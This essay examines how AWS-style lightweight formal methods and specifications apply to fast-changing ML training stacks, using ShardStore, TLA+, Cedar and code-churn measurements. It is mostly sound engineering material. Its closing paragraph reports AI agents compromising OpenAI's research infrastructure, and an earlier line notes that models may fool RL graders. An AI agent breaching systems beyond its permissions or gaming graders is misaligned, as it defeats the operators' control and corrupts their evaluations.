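# Where lightweight formal methods pay off in fast-changing machine learning research code

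## Lightweight formal methods and the layers of a training stack

Formal methods are techniques for writing a specification, which states exactly what software must do, and then using a tool to check the software or its design against that specification. In the strictest version, someone writes a mathematical proof that the code always meets its specification, and a program checks every step. Lightweight formal methods specify only part of the software's behaviour and replace the proof with automated testing or a bounded search.

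Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses lightweight formal methods on its storage and database services. A company that trains large AI models depends on its training stack, all the software that turns data and a model definition into trained weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Much of that stack is Python, and researchers rewrite parts of it all the time. Whether the methods AWS uses suit the stack depends on what those rewrites change.

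### A hash map as a specification

A key-value store is a program that saves values under names. After `put("a", 5)`, a call to `get("a")` returns 5. A production store is complicated because it keeps data on disk, caches some of it in memory, reclaims the space left by deleted items and has to survive a power cut. Its required behavior is much simpler. A hash map, the in-memory lookup table that Python calls a dictionary, gives the same answers in a few lines of code, so it can be the specification. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for ShardStore, part of Amazon's S3 storage service. The paper calls the hash map a reference model, meaning a simple program that has the same interface as the real one and defines its correct answers.

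A check against it can be this short:

```python
model, store = {}, RealStore()
for op, key, value in random_operations():
    if op == "put":
        store.put(key, value)
        model[key] = value
    elif op == "get":
        assert store.get(key) == model.get(key)
    elif op == "reboot":
        store.reboot()        # the model does not change
    assert store.contents() == model
```

This is property-based testing. A generator produces random sequences of operations, and the program checks that a stated property holds for each sequence. Here the property is that the store and the hash map agree. The `reboot` branch does nothing to the hash map because a clean restart should lose nothing, and the next line checks this. When a sequence fails, the tool drops operations and shrinks numbers for as long as the failure persists, which leaves the engineer a short example to debug. If the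 generator ignored earlier operations when choosing keys for `get`, it would rarely pick one that a `put` had stored, so Bornholt and colleagues weight the choice towards keys already in use.

The last line of the loop checks an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Invariants can also concern the program's internal state. For example, every entry in the store's index must point to data that still exists.

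The hash map also serves as an oracle, the testing term for a source of correct answers. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call this perhaps the most important use of specifications at the company. Some behaviour has no oracle. For example, Bornholt and colleagues do not test what happens when the disk fills up, because they cannot say in the abstract how much space a correct store should need, and so cannot tell a leak from a full disk.

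The loop above runs one operation at a time, while real stores serve many clients at once. Suppose two clients each add one to a counter by calling `get` and then `put`. Their four steps can interleave in six orders, and in four of those both clients read the old value before either writes, so one addition is lost. Model checking systematically explores such possibilities to find any that violate a property. The number of interleavings grows quickly, reaching about 138 billion for two threads of 20 steps each. Bornholt and colleagues therefore use one tool, Loom, to try every interleaving of small critical pieces of code, and another, Shuttle, to sample interleavings at random in tests too large to check exhaustively.

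Model checking also works on designs before any code exists. In the usual form, described in *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), an engineer writes a model in TLA+, a mathematical specification language, as a set of variables, their starting values and the actions that may change them. A checker then visits every reachable state, or every one up to some depth, and tests the invariants in each. If an invariant fails, the checker prints the sequence of actions that led to the failure.

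Code can be wrong even when its design is correct, because the programmer may have built something else. Conformance checking tests whether the real code behaves as the specification allows. The hash-map loop already does this. For a separate design model, engineers add logging to the running system and check that each recorded trace is a possible path through the model. AWS built a tool for this, PObserve, which Brooker and Desai say works on logs from both testing and production.

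### From unit tests to proof

These methods lie on a scale, with the ordinary unit test at one end. In a unit test, a programmer writes down one input and the answer it should give.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The code is right on the inputs someone chose | Any case nobody thought of |
| Property-based testing | The property held on every generated case, often millions of them | States the generator never reaches, such as a path that runs only when a cache is full |
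| Random sampling of interleavings | The property held on the sampled orders | Rare orders |
| Conformance checking of recorded traces | The recorded runs were ones the specification allows | Runs that did not happen, and events nobody logged |
| Exhaustive model checking | The property holds in every reachable state of the model, or in every state within the bound | Faults beyond the bound, and any difference between model and code |
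| Machine-checked proof | The property holds for every input and state the proof covers | A wrong or incomplete specification, and faults in whatever the proof assumes, such as the hardware |

Stronger guarantees cost more, and the cost rises steeply for the strongest ones. In the 1990s, Jackson and Wing argued in *Lightweight formal methods* for stopping short of those. Drawing on decades of experience with proof tools, they estimated that a proof costs about ten times as much as the specification, which alone was often more than a project could afford. They recommended specifying only the aspects whose risks justify the expense, in a language limited enough for a tool to analyse. They also thought nobody should begin a specification before knowing which risk it is meant to reduce.

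Later figures are in line with theirs. Bornholt and colleagues report that VeriBetrKV, a key-value store with a full proof, took seven lines of proof for each line of program. AWS uses proof mainly for security boundaries. Brooker and Desai give the example of Cedar, a language for access policies. Its developers proved security properties of one implementation and then used that implementation as the oracle for testing the production version.

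Even without a proof, a specification can take a lot of work. Cheng and colleagues had earlier written TLA+ specifications by hand for the coordination service ZooKeeper and the operating-system kernel Asterinas. This took months, partly because they had to keep the model and code in agreement. That is far more work than the hash map required, and anyone planning to use "lightweight" methods should know which level of effort to expect.

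### The layers

An AI system can contain far too much software for anyone to specify in full, so the choice of where to start matters a good deal. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured 48 open-source projects that could together make up one AI system, from data collection to serving users. With their dependencies, these projects comprise 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

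*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail the complete stack used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Training ran on up to 4,096 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, need much the same layers, plus some that Apertus needed less.

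1. Vendor libraries and kernels are closest to the hardware. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, for instance to multiply two matrices, and the chip maker supplies many of them.
2. Compilers translate the model's Python description into kernels for a particular chip. *Libtt* (2026) is a compiler and runtime for the chips of the company Tenstorrent, and it runs the training framework TorchTitan on them with no change to TorchTitan's source.
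3. Collective communication libraries move data between GPUs. Their best-known operation, all-reduce, adds up numbers from every GPU and gives each GPU the total; as *R2CC* (2025) explains, libraries commonly build it from two simpler operations, one that leaves each GPU with a share of the sum and one that passes the shares round.
4. The training framework divides the work of training a large model over many devices and fixes the execution plan, the graph of operations and communications that the devices carry out in one training step. In Olmo-core, the open framework that Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, redesigned, devices can divide the data, the model's layers or its "experts", subnetworks of which each piece of text uses only a few.
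5. Model and recipe code sets the architecture, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the rest of what researchers experiment with. The Apertus team kept theirs in a modified copy of NVIDIA's framework Megatron-LM and in launch scripts of their own.
6. Data pipelines collect and filter text and convert it into tokens, the units a model reads. The tokenized Apertus data filled about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 large files, with index files to mark where each document begins.
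7. Reinforcement-learning environments give a model tasks to attempt, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, and graders score the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, heard again and again that the most important mark of quality is a grader the model cannot fool.
8. Checkpoint and artifact storage keeps snapshots of a run so that it can resume after a failure. Olmo-core labels each saved piece by its place in the whole model, which lets a run continue on a different arrangement of devices.
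9. Job scheduling decides which job gets which machines and when. Apertus used the scheduler Slurm, with a setting that allowed only one copy of a training job to run at a time.
10. Access control and isolation limit what people, programs and models can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, tighter separation from the internet and fewer standing privileges.

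A fault in one layer can easily cause symptoms in another. Some Apertus jobs crashed at start-up, and the engineers first suspected the application, but the cause was a defect in NVIDIA's runtime compiler, several layers down. Silent errors are harder to notice because they give wrong results without a crash or an error message. Training code is prone to them because a slightly wrong calculation still produces a model. One fault in Megatron-LM delayed the calculation of certain gradients, the quantities used to adjust the weights. Coles and colleagues report that its symptom was a late rise in gradient size that destabilised large runs.

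### Three kinds of change

A specification takes work to write, and it saves work each time it catches a mistake or spares an engineer from hunting for one. It becomes less useful as the thing it describes changes. This growing mismatch is called specification drift, and a specification's break-even life is how long it must stay valid to save as much work as it took to write. In research code that people rewrite every few weeks, a specification may not stay valid that long. That depends on which of three kinds of change the code goes through, because their effects on a specification are very different.

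Code can change while what it computes stays the same. Apertus uses an unusual activation function (a simple formula that a network applies to its intermediate values) called xIELU. The original Python version did not work with PyTorch's compiler in some software versions, so engineers replaced it with a custom GPU kernel for the same function. A specification of xIELU would have remained valid, and would have been most useful during that replacement. Such changes can be large. *RATrain* (2026) reorganises when a training run loads, stores and dispatches its data, but does not change the computation graph, the batch order or the optimizer's update formula. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) takes the idea to its limit and treats code as something a language model can regenerate from a specification that people maintain.

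An interface change alters how other programs call the code. Olmo-core used to copy the number of tokens going to each expert back to the CPU, which needed these counts to set up the next operations. The redesigned version keeps them on the GPU. A test harness that supplied the counts the old way would need rewriting, but its definition of a correct answer, the rule for which expert receives which token, could stay the same.

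When the intended behaviour changes, so does the correct answer. MongoDB is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Under the textbook rule for such systems, a write counts as committed only once a majority of servers have it in durable storage. Cheng and colleagues found in the project's history that MongoDB's developers, to make writes faster, allowed a setting in which a majority need only hold the write in memory. An invariant based on the textbook rule would now report this deliberate change as a bug. Adopting xIELU in the first place was also such a change, since it altered what the model computes.

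Numerical code can change behaviour even when the formula it implements stays the same. Two kernels for the same formula may add numbers in a different order and round differently, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that even a driver update can alter how training converges. A specification for such code therefore has to include a tolerance, and setting it means deciding which rewrites count as harmless.

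Churn, the rate of change, therefore requires three separate measurements. A component whose code changes weekly but whose intended behaviour has stayed the same for years may be an excellent candidate for a specification, because the specification can catch mistakes in each rewrite. An experimental training objective that lasts two weeks probably isn't, even if it has only a few lines of code.

Outsiders mostly can't make those measurements inside a frontier lab, because the code is closed. Barber and Denain describe even the market for reinforcement-learning environments as largely hidden. Much of the evidence has to come from open frameworks such as Olmo-core and Megatron-LM, and from what companies like AWS have published about their own systems. That evidence should apply best to the lower layers, where many organisations use the same vendor libraries, and least to model and recipe code.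 Public frameworks have already been tidied up for other people to use, so their histories probably understate how often a lab rewrites its experiments.

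## What cloud providers did and how fast their code was changing

AWS's success with specifications is more relevant to a research lab because the code behind its services kept changing. AWS reports in *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) that its engineers have rewritten all the code that handles an S3 request, while keeping the interface stable, so programs customers wrote for S3 in 2006 still work unchanged. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) had already described all of Amazon's production services as under constant development, including those released years before.

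### ShardStore

ShardStore stores customers' data on the disks of S3's storage machines. AWS wrote it from scratch to replace older software and gave it the same interface, so that S3 could send a request to either one. AWS was still making that replacement when Bornholt and colleagues described ShardStore in 2021, but ShardStore already held hundreds of petabytes. They called its 44,048 lines of Rust "fast moving and frequently changing", and according to their conference slides, AWS deployed it weekly. They don't say how many lines changed in a typical week, so we can't directly compare it with a training codebase. Still, the formal methods work began while engineers were changing the design, and even the specification was open to revision.

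The reference models took only 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the store. The code that used them to check the store took 8,422 lines, so anyone who plans for the models alone will underestimate the code needed by a factor of almost twenty. Together, the models and checks add 20% to the size of the implementation. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, a blog post by two of the paper's authors, gives the increase as about 13%. That looks like a mistake, because 13% is roughly the share of the whole code base, including ordinary tests, that the models and checks make up.

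Bornholt and colleagues split correctness into three cases. In one, operations run one at a time without crashes, and the store must agree exactly with its reference model. Checking this took 4,860 lines of code.

After a power cut, a correct store may lose writes that had not yet reached the disk, and comparing the store with a plain hash map would flag each loss as a bug. Every ShardStore write returns a dependency, an object the caller can poll to learn whether the write is safely on disk. The crash tests, another 2,661 lines, require only that data reported as safe before the crash be readable afterwards, unless a later write replaced it. A store could satisfy that rule by never reporting anything as safe, so a second rule requires every dependency to report success after a clean shutdown. The team also built a version that tries every possible block-level crash state, but left it off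 by default because it ran far more slowly and found nothing new.

Simultaneous operations had to be linearizable, meaning that each must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and end. The team checked this with 901 lines of tests, using Loom for small pieces of code and Shuttle for large ones. They had no effective automated way to check crashes during simultaneous operations, so they left that case out.

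Two formal methods experts worked on this full time for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 months of expert work. The checks stopped 16 issues before production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. Judging by the descriptions, two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, not in the store. But the list also leaves out issues that engineers said they caught on their own machines before submitting their code.

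### A race the checks caught and a bug they missed

These checks can catch bugs that ordinary tests usually can't, and one of the concurrency bugs is an example. ShardStore keeps data in chunks, inside large regions of the disk called extents. It can only add to the end of an extent, so deleting an item leaves a gap. A background task called reclamation recovers the space by copying every chunk that is still referenced into another extent, then resetting the first one for reuse.

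The store's index, which maps names to locations, also lives in chunks on disk, and a record in memory lists which chunks those are. A second background task, compaction, writes recent index entries from memory to a new chunk and then adds that chunk to the record. Suppose both tasks run at once:

1. Compaction writes a new index chunk to extent 0.
2. Before compaction can add the chunk to the record, the scheduler pauses it and lets reclamation run.
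3. Reclamation picks extent 0 and finds three chunks there. Two are in the record, so it copies them to extent 2. Nothing points to the new one yet, so it discards that chunk and resets the extent.
4. Compaction resumes and adds the new chunk to the record, which now points to something that no longer exists.

The store has lost its latest index entries, and with them the location of the data they described.

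Each task is correct when it runs alone. The bug occurs only if there is a pause between two particular steps, so an ordinary test could run for a very long time without hitting it. A Loom test of about 25 lines caught it before code review. The test starts reclamation, compaction and a third thread that overwrites some keys and reads each one back, and Loom explores the ways their steps can interleave. The fix made compaction lock the extent until it had updated the record.

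The test checks only that a read after a write returns the new value. That requirement would still apply if either background task were completely rewritten.

The checks also caught a bug in a change still in progress. A developer modifying reclamation ran the property-based tests locally and found a way to lose data that hardly anyone would have thought to test. Each chunk ends with a random identifier, and a crash could cut off that identifier's last bytes. If the missing bytes happened to match the marker that opens the next chunk, reclamation would treat the damaged chunk as complete and skip the good chunk after it.

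The bug they missed involved a cache, which keeps a copy of some data in memory to avoid reading it from disk. An engineer had added one to a component, and every test configuration made it very large, so the tests rarely ran the code that handles data missing from the cache. A later change introduced a bug in that code. The tests passed, and a colleague found the bug by reading the code. Once the team made the cache smaller, the same tests found it.

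The specification was still correct, since adding a cache doesn't change the answers a store should give. But the test generator was out of date and no longer reached all of the code. Bornholt and colleagues responded partly by measuring which lines the tests run, so that they could see when new code wasn't covered. A team with fast-changing code would have to plan for this work even if its specification never changed.

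### Why upkeep stayed cheap

The experts first wrote reference models in specification languages they already knew, including Alloy and the language of the model checker SPIN, and imagined building tools to check the Rust code against them. After talking to the engineering team about long-term maintenance, they rewrote the models in Rust and kept them in the same repository as the store, though this meant giving up the extra expressive power and built-in checkers of the specification languages. An engineer could then change the model and the code together, and a colleague could review both at once.

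ShardStore's reference models also serve as mocks, the simple stand-ins that engineers often use for the layer below the one they are testing. This works because the models have the same interfaces as the real components. Tests of the outermost layer, for example, use the hash map in place of the real index. An engineer who adds a feature to the index and wants to test the layer above it usually has to add the feature to the hash map first. Leaving a model out of date can therefore break the build, and most engineers will fix a broken build long before they fix stale documentation.

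The team kept the models simple where more detail would have been hard to maintain. After a simulated disk error, some parts of an operation may have succeeded and others failed. A model that tracked which parts succeeded would depend on the store's internals, and engineers would have to revise it whenever those internals changed. Instead, the test sets a flag after the error and from then on allows the store to fail to return data, but never to return the wrong data. To keep this leniency from hiding other bugs, the team also runs the tests without simulated errors.

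It is harder to judge how far the engineers took over. People without a formal methods background had last edited 18% of the lines in the test harnesses. Three engineers had each written more than 100 lines of new checks, and four had written new concurrency tests. The 18% is a crude measure, as Bornholt and colleagues say. The other 82% may have stayed as the experts left it because it needed no changes, or because nobody else wanted to touch it. But they also report that the engineering team made almost all the updates to the models after the first version. Two years later, in *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3*, Warfield (2023), a senior engineer at Amazon and a co-author of the ShardStore paper, wrote that the checks ran on every commit and had endured as new engineers joined.

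Bornholt and colleagues concentrated on modeling components whose interfaces had become stable, because they believe the models would otherwise have taken much more work to maintain. They still argue against waiting until the whole design has settled. They think that if they had started later, they would have been tempted to write one model for the store's public interface, which would have taken less work but caught fewer bugs. Calling an internal component directly makes it easier to provoke rare situations, especially failures, and gives the engineer much less code to search when a test fails.

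The ShardStore team began with chunk storage and reclamation, trained engineers on that one model, and then extended the work to other components. They didn't try the alternative, so their choice rests on judgement, not experiment. That judgement is still useful for research code because it implies that one part of a system can be ready for a specification while the parts around it are still changing. In 2021, some of ShardStore had no such specification, and the team was still working out how to validate its message parsing, request routing and business logic.

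### Checking a design before the code exists

AWS's other main line of work checks protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages and recover from failures, rather than code. Its engineers have used TLA+ for this since 2011. By 2014, seven teams had used it on ten large systems, according to Newcombe and colleagues. The specifications they list are 102 to 939 lines long, and engineers found one to three bugs with most of them.

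The paper's most detailed example is the database DynamoDB. Tim Rath, who designed how it copies data between machines, had already tested the design heavily and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and the bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 journal version of the paper, describes a later change, when DynamoDB needed to move data between data centres. Although the intended behaviour had changed, most of the existing specification was still good. Rath added the new feature to it, and the checker found a subtle bug in the first design.

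Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code matches the verified design, and the journal version answers, "we do not know." Nothing ties a TLA+ model to the program, so rewriting the program can't break the model, but the model can't catch mistakes in the rewrite. It also doesn't help with properties nobody thought to check. The specification for a lock manager's data structure missed a bug because its author had not checked liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens.

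In many cases this separation hardly matters, because the engineer never meant to keep the model. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, found more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code repositories. In their typical account, an engineer with a hard problem learns the language in under a week, writes a model, repairs the protocol and moves on. Such a model has to stay valid only until the engineer settles the design, so it is less vulnerable to churn than anything in ShardStore.

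It is unclear how easy TLA+ is to learn, though. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level got useful results in two or three weeks. But Brooker, who co-wrote that account, later wrote with Desai that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. The accounts probably differ because the early users were volunteers, and Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche themselves put "survival bias?" next to the claim that people learn it quickly.

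AWS's response was P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is roughly how programmers who build services from many small cooperating programs already think. S3's move to strong consistency in 2020 was a major test of it. Until then, someone who saved a new version of a file and immediately read it back could, on rare occasions, get the old one. All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021) traces the problem to a cache of information about stored objects. A write could go through one part of the cache while a read went through another. The team added a component called a witness, which receives notice of every write. Before S3 answers from the cache, it checks with the witness whether the cached entry is out of date.

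That guarantee is easy to describe but hard to get right when machines fail or several clients write at once. P's *Case Studies* records that the team modelled all the core distributed protocols. According to Brooker and Desai, this removed several design bugs early. The team also used proofs, integration tests and model checking of runnable code. All Things Distributed reports that verification took more work than the implementation. AWS was deliberately changing what S3 guarantees, 14 years after launch, and it put a great deal of specification effort into that one change.

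### A model in one language and the product in another

In Cedar, AWS's language for access policies, each policy permits or forbids an action, such as reading a particular list. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a reference model of Cedar in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The model allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, a rule that takes only a few lines. The whole model has 1,673 lines. The production version, written in Rust, has 15,693 lines and also includes a parser, optimisations and helpful error messages.

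The team wrote 5,714 lines of proofs about the Lean model, showing, for example, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. They compared the model with the product through differential testing, which runs both programs on the same random inputs. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most process millions of inputs.

The team considered proving the Rust code correct directly. The available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library, and with each release the team would probably have had to restructure the code awkwardly so the tools would accept it. They also considered using the Lean program in production, but few developers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. Keeping the two programs separate let them write and optimise the Rust code as they liked.

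Writing the model and its proofs turned up four bugs, and testing found 21 more. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. In some of those ten, the Rust code was correct and the model was wrong. For example, the model rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. One disagreement came from the design of a feature that measured the length of text, because the two programs used different units. The team dropped the feature after concluding that it would confuse users.

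Finding the other 11 bugs required no reference model, which is encouraging for code that nobody has time to model. Eight were found by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that it was unchanged, and three by checking that policies the validator accepts never cause a type error.

Random testing missed some bugs here too. The validator ran forever on certain rare inputs, and testing never hit one of them. The team discovered the fault when they tried to prove in Lean that the validator always finishes. Testing also missed some parser bugs because the generator only produced policies with valid syntax.

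Each of these specifications depends on something that stays fixed, and for none of them is it the code.

| Work at AWS | What has to stay stable | What engineers can rewrite freely | What forces a new specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShardStore's reference models | The interface of each component and the meaning of its operations | Data structures, disk layout, caches, background tasks | New operations, or a different division into components |
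| TLA+ and P models | The protocol: who sends what, and what happens after a failure | The programs that carry out the protocol | A change to the protocol or its guarantees |
| Cedar's Lean model | The meaning of the policy language | The production code in Rust | A new language feature or a changed rule |

Of the methods the cloud providers used, only TLA+ and P depend on a stable protocol. A team that rewrites its protocol every month would have to write a new model each time or treat each model as disposable.

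### The claim that specifications speed up development

AWS's engineers usually present formal methods as saving effort as well as improving reliability. Brooker (2024), in *Formal Methods*, tells people who build large distributed or low-level systems without formal methods that "you're probably wasting time and money." Brooker argues that a design mistake costs less to fix before anyone has built on it. Also, once a system has customers, some of them will depend on every detail of its behaviour, including details nobody promised, so it helps to get the interface right early. Brooker also argues that formal methods speed up development in The BugBash podcast's *Scaling Correctness*. Warfield says ShardStore's checks gave the team "confidence to develop faster".

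Brooker and Desai describe how modelling a protocol for the database Aurora revealed a way to commit a distributed transaction in one and a half network round trips instead of two. Engineers would normally hesitate to make such a change, because a subtle error could corrupt data, but with a model they could check it first.

If Brooker is right, a research group in a hurry has more reason to write specifications, and the worry that they slow development is partly misplaced. But the evidence for faster development is weaker than the evidence about bugs. A bug with a 35-step failure sequence is a much more definite result than an engineer's impression of having moved faster, and none of the accounts gives development times for a comparable team that worked without specifications. The accounts also all come from a small number of people who did the work or promoted it. Brooker co-wrote three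 of them, and Warfield co-wrote the ShardStore paper. Teams that tried the methods and gave up would be unlikely to write a paper about it. Cedar is the easiest case for an outsider to check, since its code, model and tests are all public.

Brooker also limits the claim to systems with a large enough core of well-understood requirements that don't change. Where requirements come from users' opinions and evolve quickly, as with web pages or pricing logic, so much rework may be unavoidable that designing in advance loses much of its value.

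### The conditions that made it pay

Lasting interfaces are probably the condition that research code most often lacks. AWS couldn't casually change how storing and retrieving an object works, because millions of customers' programs depend on it. A researcher testing a new training objective may be running the experiment to find out what the code should compute. But the experiment will also use some operations whose meaning is settled, such as loading a checkpoint, and these are much more like ShardStore.

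AWS also had one team responsible for each component over the long term. Warfield describes teams that own their interfaces with other services and get up at three in the morning when something breaks. If a stale model breaks the build, the team that owns the component clearly has to repair it, and that team benefits from the repair. Research code often has no such owner. Someone copies a training script, changes it for one experiment and moves to another project, and whoever inherits the copy has little reason to maintain a specification they didn't write.

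Labs and cloud providers are more alike in the consequences of failure. S3 was handling tens of millions of requests a second in 2021, so a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would occur at least every couple of minutes. S3 keeps copies of data on several machines, but restoring one machine's data after a crash would still have taken a lot of network traffic and disk work, which was enough to justify ShardStore's crash checks. Failures are expensive for labs too, at least on their largest runs, as the delayed gradients in Megatron-LM showed. The case for such checks is weaker for a small experiment that someone can repeat overnight, unless the error is silent and people rely on the result.

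Start-up time is a more likely obstacle than money, since a frontier lab could presumably afford two or three specialists. ShardStore's experts needed nine months, and the store was still in use when they finished. An experimental training method that lasted six weeks would have been abandoned before they could check it.

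## Measuring which parts of a training codebase stay the same

Before writing a specification, a team can estimate how long it will stay valid. Version-control systems such as Git record and date every change to a codebase, so the team can count how often each module's code, interface and intended behaviour have changed.

### Lines, signatures and expected answers

The simplest measure is how long a line of code lasts. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests whether AI-written code lasts as long as human code, using a procedure that works for any repository. A line's lifetime starts when a team merges the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that contains it, and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it. The command `git blame --reverse` finds the last commit in which each line still existed.

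Some lines will still be unchanged when the count stops, and nobody knows how much longer they will last. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each of those lines for as long as the team has observed it. The share of lines that survive to time T is

```
S(T) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...
```

with one factor for each date up to T on which lines changed. Here d is the number that changed on that date, and n is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it. Suppose 20 of 100 lines change after one month. Another 30 are so new that the team has no later data on them. Of the remaining 50, 10 change after two months. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, whereas counting the 30 new lines as survivors would give 70%.

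The measured share of code that changes depends on the unit counted. Over at least five months, later commits changed about 35% of the human-written lines that Rahman and colleagues followed, but touched 88% of the files. Very large pull requests can also distort the result. In their example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches, so 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the pull requests were affected. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each pull request equal weight. They also leave out generated files, because rebuilding one can replace every line at once.

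Line survival doesn't show why a line changed. Renaming a variable counts as a change to every line that mentions it, while a one-character edit to a training objective can alter what the model learns. Small differences between modules may also come from the method of analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 22 versions of a comparison between human code and code from an AI agent called Devin. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 versions when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

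To measure interface changes, a team can compare each public function's signature (its name, parameters and their default values) before and after every commit. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, built a tool that does this for Python, looking for 17 patterns such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the changes it flagged. One confirmed 90 and the other 88.

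The tool counts changes to functions that nobody calls. Also, no signature check can detect a change in a function's behavior that leaves its signature the same. For example, training code often passes a single `config` object between functions, so a function can start to require a new setting in that object without changing its signature.

Default values are easy to overlook. *PCREQ* (2025) cites a finding that 79% of breaking changes to defaults in the machine learning library scikit-learn directly affect training and evaluation. In *DepRadar*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how Transformers, a widely used library of models, mishandled the default for a scaling factor on one type of chip. Users who hadn't set the factor themselves could get inaccurate results with no error message.

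The tests in a version history give a rough, indirect record of intended behaviour. An engineer who edits the expected answer in a unit test has often decided that the code should behave differently. To estimate how often intended behaviour changes, a team can count the commits that edit these answers, including stored outputs such as a saved loss curve, and ignore commits that change only how a test calls the code.

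Someone still has to check why each answer changed. An old test may have recorded a bug, so the fix changes both the code and the test. A new GPU may round differently, so an engineer saves a new loss curve even though the intended calculation is the same. This measure also misses untested behaviour, which could be most of the behaviour in experimental code.

If there are thousands of commits, a language model could do the first sorting. In their second study, Rahman and colleagues had people and three language models label why commits changed code. The models agreed with the people about as well as two people agreed with each other, scoring 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38.

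### One module over a year

A hypothetical module decides which training examples each GPU reads. With four GPUs and a batch of 16 examples numbered from 0, GPU 1 should read examples 1, 5, 9 and 13. The module's tests contain 12 expected lists like this one.

| Month | What happens | Lines of code | Signature | Expected lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An engineer writes the module | 400 new | New | 12 new |
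| March | A colleague rewrites it for speed | 250 replace all 400 | Same | Same |
| June | One object replaces two parameters | 20 of 250 change | Changes once | Same, though every test calls the function differently |
| September | A coding agent rewrites it for new storage | 300 replace all 250 | Same | Same |

None of January's lines survive past March, and none of March's survive past September. Judged by its lines, this module looks like a poor candidate for a specification. But its whole specification could be one line:

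```python
expected = [i for i in range(batch_size) if i % num_gpus == gpu]
```

If written in January, that check would have covered both rewrites and still been correct in December, though the code that runs the comparison would have needed one edit in June.

By contrast, a training objective can change often while almost all of its code stays the same. If researchers change the formula on one line of a 400-line file every two weeks, more than 99% of the lines are unchanged after a year, but the correct output has changed 26 times.

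One year without a change is weak evidence that a module is stable. A module that changes at random, three times a year on average, still has about a 5% chance of going a year without a change. A team can get a better estimate by pooling similar modules. If thirty of them all went a year without a change, that would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that each changes at most about once in ten years on average.

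### How often training code changes

The best published counts are in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over three months, ByteDance ran 778,135 jobs, and engineers restarted training jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, so most jobs had no such restart.

The largest runs had many updates to their code or data. Wan and colleagues followed two production runs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a model of more than 70 billion parameters for three months, and engineers updated it 20 times, about once every four or five days. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month and had 31 updates, about one a day. The company's management system also rolled the code back 12 times in the first run and 14 times in the second, after failures that a restart had not fixed or that followed recent changes.

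Many updates were for speed. Engineers started each run with a simple version of the code and kept improving it, which raised GPU efficiency by factors of 1.25 and 1.58. After some restarts at ByteDance, engineers reran the last few training steps with the new code to check that the loss, the measure of the model's error, matched the old values bit for bit. The old version could serve as the oracle because the new code was required to produce the same result.

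Other updates deliberately changed the training. Engineers skipped troublesome batches or adjusted settings such as the learning rate, and later stages of a run used different data and longer texts. Wan and colleagues don't count the two kinds of update separately, so it isn't clear how often a specification of the intended result would have stayed valid.

Meta has described a larger rewrite in less detail. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company rebuilt its pretraining stack over nine months, changing the model's architecture, the optimisation and the choice of data. It also has a new reinforcement-learning stack. The Next Web (2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as writing that the company rebuilt its AI stack "from scratch". These launch announcements leave out how much code Meta replaced and which libraries it kept. But a new architecture changes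 what the code should compute, so a specification of the old model would have lost much of its value.

Infrastructure requirements can change suddenly too. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions, and teams had to reconfigure their workflows. A specification of what training jobs were allowed to access would have needed revision almost immediately.

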